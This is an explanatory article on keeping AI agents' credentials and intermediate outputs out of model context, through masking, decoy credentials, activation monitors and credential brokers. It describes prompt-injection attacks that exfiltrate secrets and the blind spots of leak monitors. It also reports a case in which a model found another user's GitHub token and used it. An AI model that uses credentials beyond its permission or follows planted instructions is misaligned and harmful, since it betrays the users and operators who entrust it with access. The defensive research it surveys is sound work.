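# Limiting an AI agent's access to its own earlier secrets, tool credentials and intermediate outputs

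## What an agent re-reads between tool calls

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the tool calls the model writes. A tool call is a short structured request, such as one to read a file or run a command. Tool calls let a system that only produces text send emails, query databases and install software. Much of that work needs a credential, which is a value that grants access, such as a password, an API key or an access token. The work also produces a lot of intermediate text, including file contents, error messages and the reasoning trace that many current models write before an answer or a tool call.

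By default, an agent keeps nearly all of its earlier secrets, credentials and intermediate outputs and sends them back to the model at every step. A model that could not read the result of its last command would have trouble choosing the next one. But a password that appears at step two is then sent again to the provider (the company that runs the model) at every later step. Engineers restrict this re-reading by holding credentials in a separate program, masking them, allowing a single read, deleting old tool outputs, or dropping or encrypting the model's reasoning. These methods can reduce convenience or task performance, and they fail when the model can work out the withheld value from what remains.

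### The loop

The model itself runs nothing. In the cycle that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out for tools on the developer's side, the work alternates between the model and an ordinary program:

1. The agent sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The agent runs the tool and collects the tool output, the text that the tool returns.
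4. The agent sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool output.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without asking for a tool.

A model's context is all the text it receives in one call. The transcript is the stored record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs from which the agent builds the next context. In a simple agent the two are almost the same, but several ways of limiting access work by making them differ.

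The re-reading happens in step 4. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent appends each tool output to the old prompt and sends the whole thing again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If every step adds about $s$ tokens (words or pieces of words), call $n$ sends about $ns$ tokens, and a task of $n$ calls sends about $s \cdot n(n+1)/2$ in total, which Bolin notes is quadratic growth. Anything that enters the transcript after call $k$ is sent again in each of the $n-k$ later calls, so a password that the agent fetches after the first of forty calls goes to the provider 39 times.

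A provider can reuse its earlier computation only for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. With this reuse, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly instead. When a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex therefore appends a new message where it can rather than editing the old one. Removing a password from an early message forces the provider to reprocess everything after it.

### What the model keeps between calls

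Between tool calls, an agent can re-read only what somebody sends or stores for it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, with the full history sent in each request, and OpenAI describes its text-generation requests the same way.

The provider can store the agent's history between calls. OpenAI offers conversation objects that hold messages, tool calls and tool outputs on its servers. It saves individual responses for 30 days by default, but items in a conversation object have no such limit. Anthropic has a shorter-lived equivalent called message threads, and its *Release notes* date the beta launch to November 2026. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Both arrangements reduce how much the agent uploads but not how much the model reads, and OpenAI still bills every earlier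 token in a chain of responses as input. According to Bolin, Codex doesn't use OpenAI's storage, partly to serve customers who have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data.

Two common features interrupt the accumulation of context. When the context nears its maximum size, many agents compact it, replacing older messages with a summary. An agent may also give a subtask to a second agent, called a subagent, which starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* presents both as ways to save space, and neither reliably keeps a secret. A summary can repeat a password, and when a user resumes an old session, Anthropic's software restores the full context from the earlier turns.

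### A deployment agent

In an invented example, an employee asks a company's deployment agent to put the new version of a booking program on a test server, keep a log and report back. The server's access token is in the file `deploy.env`. The job takes three calls to the model.

At the first call, the model has only its instructions and the request, and it asks to read `deploy.env`. At the second, it also has the file's contents, and it writes a command that deploys the program with the access token as an argument and saves the output to `deploy.log`. This deployment program prints the full command it receives, including the token. At the third call, the model reads all of this and writes a summary for the employee.

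| Item in the context | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool list, employee's request | no token | no token | no token |
| Reasoning trace before the first tool call | – | no token | no token |
| Tool call: read `deploy.env` | – | no token | no token |
| Tool output: contents of `deploy.env` | – | **TOKEN** | **TOKEN** |
| Reasoning trace before the second tool call | – | – | **perhaps TOKEN** |
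| Tool call: the deployment command | – | – | **TOKEN** |
| Tool output: what the command printed | – | – | **TOKEN** |
| Copies in the context | 0 | 1 | 3 or more |
| Places outside the context | `deploy.env` | `deploy.env`, transcript | `deploy.env`, transcript, `deploy.log` |

The agent opened the file once, but two calls later its context contains at least three copies of the token. The obvious fix is to delete the tool output that first contained the token, but that would leave at least two copies in place. Those are derived copies, meaning summaries, notes, files or messages that carry information from an earlier item. The model may also have quoted the token while planning its command, and the company usually can't read the full reasoning trace to find out. If the final summary mentions the token too, the employee may well paste that summary into a ticket.

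### Where the token can persist

The places differ mostly in how long they last and who thinks to clean them.

- The transcript. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes transcripts to the user's disk as plain text. If a command prints a credential, Anthropic warns, the value goes into the transcript file, and the operating system's file permissions are its only protection. Claude Code normally deletes these files after 30 days; it keeps them that long, Anthropic explains, so that users can resume sessions.
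- Environment variables, the named values that an operating system hands to a program when it starts. Developers often put credentials there to keep them out of files. A command that the agent runs normally inherits them, and if it prints its environment they become tool output.
- Files. Besides the original there may be working copies. Claude Code can give the model a scratchpad directory for drafts and intermediate results, which the command for purging a project's data does not touch. It also leaves behind heap snapshots, debugging dumps of the program's memory that a user can request, and those contain the full conversation and any credentials the process held.
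- Logs, such as `deploy.log`, and whatever records the server and the provider keep.
- Long-term memory, the notes an agent saves for later sessions. Claude Code's age-based clean-up skips its memory files, so a token written there can outlive the transcript it came from.
- Summaries, both the report to the user and the ones that compaction produces. OpenAI's current compaction method returns an encrypted item that stands in for the old conversation, and the company could not inspect it for the token.
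- Reasoning traces, which the agent has to send back to the provider while a task with tools is under way. How long earlier reasoning then stays in the context depends on the provider and the model.

### What can go wrong

An outsider may plant instructions in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it by the involvement of a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. A lecture slide from UT Austin gives an example similar to the deployment agent, in which a user asks for a code review and a README file in the repository contains instructions for the agent to fetch a secret and upload it.

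David C, who works on platform security at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this weakness may never have a complete fix. He compares it with an older flaw that let attackers slip commands into database queries. Developers fixed that flaw by making databases handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C advises designers to limit what a successful attack can do.

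OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches the same advice from experience with ChatGPT. The attacks OpenAI sees most often try to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says most of the cases it knows of fail because the model refuses, but this is a company's account of its own product and can't cover attacks nobody noticed. It also reports that a 2025 attack, an email that looked like routine office follow-up, worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. One attack tested with one request doesn't establish a general success rate, but it is reason to worry about any agent with a live token in its context. Re-reading increases the risk because the secret and the planted text don't have to arrive together. For example, a token from step two is still in the context when the agent opens a hostile web page at step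 fifty.

A secret can leak without an attacker, for example when the agent attaches `deploy.log` to a bug report or somebody shares a transcript to show a colleague what went wrong. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* lists conversation history, logs and later tool calls as the places where a secret can leak once an agent has received it in plain text. Good security practice can also spread secrets. David C recommends enough logging to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output, but a log of all that would also contain every credential that passed through the context.

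The remaining danger is that the model uses the credential beyond the task. Suppose the company's token gives access to both the test server and the live server. The deployment fails, and the model, looking for a workaround, writes a command that changes something on the live server. This can happen without a leak or an outsider. An attacker can also cause such misuse. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it can be talked into using privileges that the attacker lacks. In the worst case, this is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

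### Four kinds of limit

The word "hidden" is ambiguous, because a value can be hidden from the model, the user, the provider or an outsider. The available limits keep it from different parties.

The strictest limit is to keep a secret's value out of the context entirely. AWS supplies a small wrapper program that does this. The model writes a placeholder that names the secret, and the wrapper substitutes the real value only inside the process that runs the command. This hides the value from the model, the model's provider, and any outsider who obtains the transcript. The user's access to the secret store doesn't change. A broker applies the same limit from outside the agent, as a separate program that holds the credential and adds it to approved requests. AWS calls its wrapper a best-effort defence and "not a security boundary". One reason may be that a deployment program that prints the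 command it received would put the real token into the tool output. The model can also still use a secret it can't see, so the danger of use beyond the task mostly remains.

With a one-time read, the agent can retrieve a stored value once, and the store refuses every later request, whether it comes from the model at a later step, the user, or an outsider who has found the reference to the secret. In the deployment example, this rule alone would achieve little, because the first read puts the token in a tool output, and the agent then re-sends it without reading the store again.

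Clearing removes the value from the context after it has entered, while the task continues. From then on, the model can't read it, and neither can an outsider who can reach it only through the model. The provider has already received the value, and the user normally still has it in the transcript if the agent clears only the context. Planted instructions that arrive before the clearing can still reach the token, and the clearing must also cover derived copies.

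The last limit keeps the value in the conversation, but in a form that one party, usually the user, cannot read. Encrypted reasoning blocks are the main example. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the user's software receives at most a summary of the model's reasoning, together with the full trace in encrypted form, which it stores and sends back. Anthropic's server then decrypts the trace and gives the model its original reasoning again. OpenAI's blocks work similarly, and Bolin notes that for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. An outsider who steals the transcript gets only ciphertext for that part, but the provider and the model can both read the reasoning in full. If the deployment agent's model quoted the access token while planning its command, the company is storing a copy that it cannot search for and that the model can read at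 the next call.

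## How credentials enter the transcript and how they are masked there

Credentials often enter a transcript through ordinary program output. For example, a developer might add a line that prints a token to check that a login worked, then forget to remove it. This does little harm on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the token is recorded in the transcript as tool output.

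### Leaks from agent skills

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how common this is. An agent skill is an installable package of written instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as collecting data from web pages. The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a snapshot of the 170,226 available on the SkillsMP marketplace in February 2026.

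The researchers cut the sample to 3,156 candidates with a keyword search, then an analysis of what each skill does with the credentials it mentions. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container holding fake credentials, each marked with a string unique to the skill so that any leak could be traced to its source. Every candidate ran three times on its advertised task and three times on material containing planted instructions. In these runs, 1,427 skills behaved suspiciously. Three of the researchers reviewed those by hand to separate leaks from uses of a credential that the skill declared and needed. They judged 907 skills harmless, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious, so about 3.1% of the original sample leaked credentials.

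The careless skills contained 1,371 separate issues, which fall into four patterns:

| Pattern | Where the credential appears | Issues (of 1,371) | Skills (of 437) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Console logs, debug output, API responses | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 (80.5%) |
| Hardcoded credentials | Source code, documentation, configuration files | 249 (18.2%) | 107 (24.5%) |
| Insecure storage | Command-line arguments, process parameters, URLs | 110 (8.0%) | 77 (17.6%) |
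| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files, caches | 5 (0.4%) | 5 (1.1%) |

The 80.5% is the share of vulnerable skills with at least one case of information exposure. The last column adds up to more than 100% because a skill can show several patterns. About 2% of all the sampled skills had information exposure. It makes up 73.5% of the careless issues, or 59% of all issues when the 337 in malicious skills are included.

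Chen and colleagues blame credential leaks on agent frameworks feeding program output to the model. Their counts mostly support this, since 394 of the 520 affected skills leaked through logs and printed output. One Google Workspace skill, for example, printed the user's access token and the refresh token used to get new ones.

The claim that 466 of the 520 skills leak "during normal execution" seems to count reading hostile content in the course of a skill's usual job as normal execution. By the paper's own classification, 237 of the vulnerable skills leaked at most once in three ordinary runs and failed when they met planted instructions. The credentials were also fake, so a confirmed leak means that a value reached some output, not that anyone tested a login with it. The 3.1% may be too low, though, because the code analysis worked fully only for Python and JavaScript and could not follow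 a credential once the code copied it into another variable.

An agent can also search for a credential itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a case from internal use of the model during late-stage training. A user asked the model to make a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched for a credential instead of asking the user to log in, found a misplaced GitHub personal access token on an internal system and used it. According to the system card, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

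### Replacing known patterns

Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from program output before the model receives it. Many credentials have a distinctive format. Amazon's cloud access keys begin with `AKIA`, for example, and private keys usually have a standard header line. A pattern-based redactor searches for these formats and replaces each match with a placeholder such as `[API_KEY_1]`.

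The redactor's position determines who still receives the real value. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) covers names and phone numbers rather than credentials, but the same design works for both. The redactor runs after the service has assembled the prompt and before it calls the model, so the provider, the application logs and the stored traces all receive the same placeholder. An agent may need the filter earlier. Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent program, both store transcripts that can contain tool output, and a filter on outgoing requests alone would leave the real value in those files. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests rules that deny the agent access to credential files, and it lets users turn off transcript writing.

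Pattern matching fails when a credential appears in a form that no rule covers. Xia and Park (2026) describe such a case in *SlotGuard*, from an audit of agent session logs. A debugging command listed the running processes, and one process had an Azure OpenAI key in its command line as a fallback for an empty environment variable. A scanner that expects `api_key=` followed by a value can easily miss this. An engineer can add a rule afterwards, but by then the key has already gone to the provider.

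Encoding and splitting cause a more basic problem, because a pattern matches only the text as written. A key encoded in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, no longer has its usual prefix. If a key is split between two tool outputs, a pattern may match neither half. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions and found that a redactor with typed placeholders, which label the kind of value they replace, still leaked 23.5% of them. Splitting seems to explain the whole failure, since that is 200 credentials and the test contained 200 split values, all of which leaked.

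A filter can also remove every exact match and still let the same information through in other words. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested a filter on the messages that one agent hands to another. Exact repeats of forbidden phrases fell to 0 of 288 on two models, and task success stayed above 99%. A manual check still found some forbidden information reworded, but it covered only the highest-risk messages, so it doesn't show how often this happens overall. An agent can't paraphrase a random forty-character token, but it can easily describe a password made from a company name and a year.

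Broader rules catch more secrets but also more harmless text. A rule for US Social Security numbers, which have three, two and four digits separated by hyphens, will also remove a part number with the same layout. Even a correct match can remove information the model needs. Replacing a whole file path with `PATH` hides the file's folder and whether it is a program or a PDF. If a key is replaced with `API_KEY`, the model may treat the credential as missing or write a command that no longer parses.

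### How SlotGuard keeps the useful details

Xia and Park designed SlotGuard to hide values while keeping these details. It runs on the user's machine, between the agent and the model provider, and works in four steps:

1. **Detect.** Rules look for credentials, paths, email addresses and internal hostnames in prompts, tool calls and tool outputs before they enter the transcript. A small local model can suggest further items, such as filenames that reveal something confidential. SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if that exact text appears in the input.
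2. **Replace.** SlotGuard stores the real value in a table for the session and gives the model a placeholder. For a path, it keeps the useful parts, so `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. For a credential, it makes up a fake one in the same format.
3. **Plan.** The model reads the placeholder and writes its next tool call with it.
4. **Restore.** Before the tool runs, SlotGuard checks that a path placeholder is in the table, has the right type and points inside the permitted folders. It restores a credential only if a local tool call needs it. A made-up credential that isn't in the table stays as it is.

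The placeholders have to be consistent without giving away what they replace. For a path or name $v$ of type $\tau(v)$, SlotGuard computes the identifier

$$u_s(v)=\mathrm{HMAC}_{k_s}(\tau(v)\,\|\,v),$$

where $\|$ joins the two items and $k_s$ is a secret key for that session. HMAC is a keyed hash, a scrambling function that gives the same result for the same input and key. The model can therefore tell that two mentions refer to the same file, but the provider, which lacks the key, can't check a guessed filename against the identifier. (Xia and Park write the placeholders with simple numbers, as above, to make them readable.)

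For a credential $v$, let $m(v)$ be the features that SlotGuard keeps, such as the prefix, length and permitted characters. SlotGuard draws the fake value at random from all strings with those features. If the sampling is ideally random, the fake value reveals nothing about the real one beyond $m(v)$. The surrounding text can still reveal a good deal, such as which company's database a password opens.

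In the deployment example, SlotGuard would replace the token in `deploy.env` with a fake one before the model's second call. The model would write its command with the fake token, and SlotGuard would restore the real one as the command ran. The deployment program would then print the real token. Because that value is already in the session table, SlotGuard could replace it again before the output reached the transcript, but the real token would still be in `deploy.log`.

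SlotGuard also records links between a protected value and its later appearances, including fragments and simple derived forms. Credential leakage was 23.5% with either typed placeholders or realistic fake values alone, and adding the links to the fake values reduced it to 0 of 852. In a separate test with 9,229 file paths, SlotGuard removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive. Both results come from data the researchers made themselves, with the secrets already labelled. Xia and Park say the links depend on keywords and patterns and do not cover paraphrases or longer chains of inference.

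The study measured the drawbacks of masking on 200 synthetic tasks with four models. In this table, "generic" means plain labels, and "typed" means placeholders in the style of VibeGuard, a redaction tool that can restore the original values.

| Tasks completed with | Kimi-K2.6 | gpt-5.4 | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Generic | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
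| Typed | 21.5% | 20.5% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| SlotGuard | 100% | 98% | 93.5% | 89.5% |

The 2.5% is so low because generic labels usually can't be turned back into real values, which made most of these tasks close to impossible under that method. Typed placeholders are a fairer comparison, and SlotGuard still does far better than they do. The pattern held with file names from TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, where SlotGuard matched the unmasked score for three models and fell 7.5 points below it for DeepSeek. That test measured only whether the model chose the right file, and its 160 items came from 40 files, so it doesn't show how often an agent would finish a real job.

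Masking causes little delay. The rules take about 14 millionths of a second for a typical turn, and the optional local model takes about three quarters of a second. In a test with 30 filenames, the model raised the share of sensitive names found from 40% to 100%. Judging from the reported scores, about one in six of the names flagged with its help was harmless.

SlotGuard protects against a provider that runs the model correctly but may keep what it receives. It assumes that the user's machine, files and tools are trustworthy. Xia and Park say that it cannot stop a prompt injection from sending data out. Planted text might get the model to write a command that sends a placeholder to an outsider, and SlotGuard's restore step could then replace the placeholder with the real value. A broker can reduce this risk by adding a credential only to approved requests. SlotGuard would not have made much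 difference in the GitHub case either, because it hides a token from the provider but still lets the agent use it.

A value that the detector misses goes to the provider like any other text. SlotGuard let through one of 24 difficult inputs, the path of a private SSH key, which is a file that can give access to other machines. If the model repeats a missed secret in its hidden reasoning, a local filter can't remove it from the encrypted block. Xia and Park did not test whether a determined attacker could work out masked values from the rest of the transcript.

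### Decoy credentials and the model's internal signals

Where masking is incomplete, a monitor can try to catch credential theft as it happens. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested two methods: decoy credentials and a detector that reads the model's internal signals.

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake key placed where a thief would find it. No legitimate task needs it, so its appearance in the agent's output is strong evidence of a leak. In the prototype, the tools take real credentials from a separate table, and the decoys sit in the context. If an attacker can see $m$ real credentials and $k$ decoys and picks one at random, the chance of detection is

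$$\Pr(\text{detect})=\frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta),$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that the monitor misses a leaked decoy. The prototype caught 99% of single leaked decoys. With one real credential and four decoys, that gives $0.8 \times 0.99$, or about 79%. But the formula assumes that the attacker can't tell them apart. If the context shows which key opens the database, the attacker can take that one and ignore the rest.

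Chauhan and Revankar therefore tried to make the decoys realistic. For each type of credential, they counted how often one character follows another in real examples, added random noise to the counts and generated new strings from them. The noise limits how much any one real credential can influence the decoys, but it does not guarantee that a decoy will pass for a real key.

The internal-signal detector looks for an attack before the model has written anything. It reads activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from the last quarter of the model's layers at the end of the prompt. Because the model processes text in order, activations at the end can reflect both an early password and a later request to steal it, while those at the password can't reflect the request.

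The detector then measures how unusual these activations are. For layer $\ell$, it computes

$$d_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{(z_{\ell,i}-\mu_{\ell,i})^2}{\sigma_{\ell,i}^2+\lambda}},$$

where $z_{\ell,i}$ is the $i$-th activation, $\mu_{\ell,i}$ and $\sigma_{\ell,i}^2$ are its average and variance over 500 ordinary prompts, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. A small classifier, trained on examples of attacks and ordinary requests, turns the distances from all the monitored layers into a decision.

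On a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-2.5, the detector had an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.73 for a simple text search. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random ordinary prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking for the credential in Base64 or another encoding weakened several of the text filters, but the detector stayed accurate because it doesn't depend on how the model writes its answer.

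A separate test combined the methods on single requests:

| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on outgoing text | 55% | 8% |
| Text search for decoys | 30% | 0% |
| Activation detector | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype without the activation detector | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, a monitor that checked every model call would raise at least one false alarm in about half of all harmless forty-call tasks, if its errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure could be lower. Even so, a company that stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

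The activation results also come from favourable conditions. The researchers knew where the credentials were, and they tested only open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They did not check whether a detector trained on one model works on another, and they call for independent replication. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface normally can't read the model's activations, so the provider would have to run this defence.

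The prototype also monitors for slow leaks, in which an attacker extracts a secret a few characters at a time. The monitor estimates how many bits of the secret each reply reveals and blocks the conversation when the total passes a limit. In 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, it caught 90% of the attacks with no false blocks, while a moderation model that judged each turn separately caught 12%. The attacks the monitor missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. The total is only an estimate, and a single turn can add at most about 4.1 bits to it, which is less than the information in one random letter or digit.

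None of these tests covers credentials passed in the arguments of tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this "a severe structural blind spot", because many agents use credentials mainly in tool calls. The deployment agent does this when it puts the access token into its command. If a planted instruction made it send the token to another server, the token would leave in a tool call, and a monitor that checks only the agent's written replies would not detect it. Chauhan and Revankar propose checking the arguments for decoys and adding any found to the leakage total before the tool runs.

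## Brokers and proxies that use a credential on the agent's behalf

A planted instruction can make the deployment agent send its command to the wrong server, but the attacker doesn't get the token if the command contains only a placeholder and a broker adds the real token only for approved destinations. SlotGuard also gives the model placeholders, but it replaces them with the real values on the machine where the agent runs its tools. A broker normally keeps the real values off that machine, or at least outside the agent's part of it.

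### One request from start to finish

Suppose the company runs the deployment agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment whose only route to the network goes through a broker. The file `deploy.env` contains the placeholder `__deploy_token__`, and the test server accepts new versions of the booking program as web requests. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* and Docker's *Architecture* describe nearly the same sequence for such a request:

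1. The agent reads `deploy.env`, and the model writes the deployment command with the placeholder in it.
2. The deployment program prepares a request to the test server. It puts the placeholder in a header, one of the labelled lines at the start of a web request. The sandbox's network settings send the request to the broker.
3. The broker identifies the agent and checks whether the policy allows it to contact this server. If not, the request stops here.
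4. The broker finds the credential that belongs to this destination and loads the real token into its own memory.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request.
6. The test server's response comes back through the broker to the agent.

The deployment program still prints its full command, but the command now contains `__deploy_token__` instead of the real token. The transcript, `deploy.log` and any reasoning that quotes the command contain the same harmless text. The company no longer has to find and delete derived copies of the token, because the agent never had it.

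The agent can also send no credential. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy (a program that receives requests and passes them on) that overwrites the login header for each service it recognises, whatever the agent put there. With this proxy, the placeholder is mostly for agents that won't start without a key. Infisical, which develops a broker called Agent Vault, prefers to replace placeholders wherever they occur in a request, which removes the need to configure where each service's credential goes.

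### Why the proxy has to open encrypted traffic

Most web requests travel over TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, which hides a request's headers and contents from everyone between the sending program and the server. A proxy that only forwards the encrypted data can determine roughly where it is going, but can't find or replace the placeholder.

The proxy therefore has to be one end of the encrypted connection. microsandbox, a program for running code in isolation, does this with certificates. A web server normally proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the other side trusts, so the operator adds the proxy's own certificate authority to the sandbox's trusted list. When the agent connects to the test server, the proxy creates a certificate in that server's name, and the agent's software accepts it. The proxy can then read and change the request before sending it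 to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) calls this technique, which an eavesdropper would also use, "man-in-the-middle by design".

This makes the proxy a valuable target. It can read everything the agent exchanges with the server, including customer data unrelated to the credential. Anyone who steals its certificate authority's private key could impersonate other websites to any sandbox that trusts that authority. By default, microsandbox keeps one authority on the host, the computer that runs the sandboxes, and reuses it. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, creates a new authority for each sandbox, which limits the damage from a stolen key to that sandbox.

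Some traffic can't be opened this way, such as connections to many databases, which don't use web requests, or to a service that may require a certificate from the client itself. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that an operator can exempt such a connection from decryption, but OpenShell then can't replace placeholders or inspect requests on it. Docker's proxy won't add a stored credential to an unencrypted HTTP request, which anyone along the route could read.

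### Where three designs keep the real value

Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. Even an agent with administrator rights inside the microVM can't find the credential there, because the proxy runs outside it on the user's computer. Docker stores the real value in the operating system's keychain. On Linux machines without a keychain, it uses an ordinary file, and any process that can read that file can take the credential. Docker can also fetch a credential from 1Password or AWS when the proxy needs it. By default, it keeps a fetched service credential for 55 minutes before fetching it again.

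The proxy protects only the credentials the user has given it. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can read any `.env` file in a project folder shared with the sandbox, even in the mode where the agent can't change the original files. If `deploy.env` still contained the real token, the proxy would not hide it, so the company would first have to move the token into Docker's store. A kit, which is an add-on that configures a sandbox, can also turn on a setting that sends real login tokens into the sandbox.

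OpenShell splits the broker's work between a gateway, which stores the credentials, and a supervisor for each sandbox, which checks the sandbox's requests and adds credentials where the policy allows. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier version that ran the supervisor inside every sandbox workload. In NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the supervisor runs outside the workload, and the agent's side of the boundary holds no service credentials. If the supervisor disconnects, OpenShell freezes the agent.

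A request must pass two checks before OpenShell adds a credential, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*. The network policy must allow the requesting program to contact the destination, and the credential's settings must list the destination's host, port and path. If only the network policy allows the request, the supervisor refuses it with an error. OpenShell also records a fingerprint of each approved program when it first runs and blocks the program if the file later changes. Without that check, an agent could replace an approved program with its own code.

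The AWS wrapper, `asm-exec`, works without a proxy. It looks up the secret that the model's command refers to, puts the value into the command's arguments and starts the command as a child process (a program launched by another program). A separate check, called a hook, blocks the agent's direct attempts to fetch secrets and directs it to the wrapper. AWS (2026) announced that together these measures "ensure plaintext secrets never appear in model context, session logs, or agent memory". In its documentation, however, AWS calls the method a best-effort defence, not a security boundary, and says it can't block every workaround.

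The secret's real value exists in the memory of `asm-exec` and in the arguments of the child process, and both normally run on the same machine as the agent's other commands. NVIDIA tells its users not to pass secrets as arguments, because they show up in the list of running processes. Xia and Park's audit found an Azure key that had reached a transcript this way. A two-second deployment exposes the secret only briefly, but a database session might expose it all afternoon.

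The agent's environment also keeps a way to fetch secrets, because the wrapper needs one. The hook blocks the routes that AWS lists. It loads only when a session starts, so a user who installs it mid-session has no protection until the next session. AWS recommends limiting which secrets the agent's account may read and monitoring how it uses them.

| | Docker Sandboxes | NVIDIA OpenShell | AWS `asm-exec` |
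|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent has | A stand-in such as `proxy-managed` | A placeholder | A reference that names the secret |
| What adds the real value | A proxy on the user's computer | A supervisor outside the sandbox | A wrapper that starts the command |
| Where the plaintext exists | Keychain or file, then the proxy | Gateway, then the supervisor | Wrapper's memory and child process's arguments |
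| What else could read it | Programs on the user's computer with access to the keychain or file | Programs that gain access to the gateway or supervisor | Programs on the agent's machine that can list process arguments |
| What it works with | HTTPS requests | Web traffic that the supervisor can inspect | Commands that take a secret as an argument |

In all three designs, the service at the other end also receives the real credential. The AWS design hides it least well from the agent's own machine, but it needs no certificate authority and can log in to an ordinary database, which the other two can't do by rewriting web requests.

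### A test of one broker by its maker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether sandboxed code could obtain a credential that a broker held for it. The product was Corvic Security Vault, made by Corvic AI, where all five authors work.

In this product, the agent's code sees only the names of connectors. Each connector stores a service's address, its credential and the header that carries the credential. The vault adds the header to requests to that address. The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, using Python code inside Corvic's sandbox. Each experiment used one connector and a fixed list of probes, and the researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

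The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and mainly searched the sandbox for credentials. The code checked environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files and the folders where servers often store secrets. It also tried two internal addresses where programs on cloud servers can often get credentials. The second experiment used a GitHub connector to check that the credential reached GitHub and no other site. Both experiments also sent requests to echo services, which are websites that send back whatever they receive, and to OpenAI's API, which should return an error saying the login was missing.

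All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub accepted a request the code sent without a credential, so the vault must have added one. None of the 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of the 12 file locations checked existed. Three echo services returned no credential, and OpenAI's interface rejected the requests. The cloud addresses didn't respond within six seconds.

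The FRED connector, however, failed because it was set up to send the key in a header. FRED expects the key in the web address, so it returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues treat this as a configuration fault that exposed nothing. They report it separately from the 16 probes, although the total counts GitHub's successful call as a pass. Because FRED's call failed, GitHub is the only service for which they showed both that the credential arrived and that other sites didn't get it.

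Sixteen passes are weak evidence about how often such a boundary fails. Even if the probes had been a random sample, a failure rate as high as 17% would still produce 16 passes in a row about one time in twenty:

$$(1-0.17)^{16}\approx 0.05.$$

The sample wasn't random, and Kenney and colleagues say that no confidence interval would be meaningful. The search for leaked values relied partly on common token formats, so it could have missed keys in unusual formats. The researchers did not test redirects (replies that send a program to another address), browser tools or an approved service that an attacker had taken over. They used a fixed script rather than a model reading hostile text, and they consider an established prompt-injection test the most useful next step.

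The test does support the narrower claim that, in this configuration, ordinary code could use a GitHub credential without finding it in any of the usual places. That result is useful, but it would be more convincing if it came from someone who doesn't sell the product.

### Misuse of an authorised connection

An agent can do a great deal of harm with a credential it can't read. With Docker, for example, the private SSH key stays on the user's computer, but programs in a sandbox can by default request signatures made with it. A hostile program can't copy the key for later use, but while it can reach the signing service, it can log in wherever the key works and the network policy allows.

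Kenney and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5, before and after adding a vault, and multiplied the two ratings to get a score. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but a connector with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15, and prompt injection from 25 to 12. These scores are the researchers' opinions, not measurements, but their order makes sense because a broker protects the token without reducing what the token can do.

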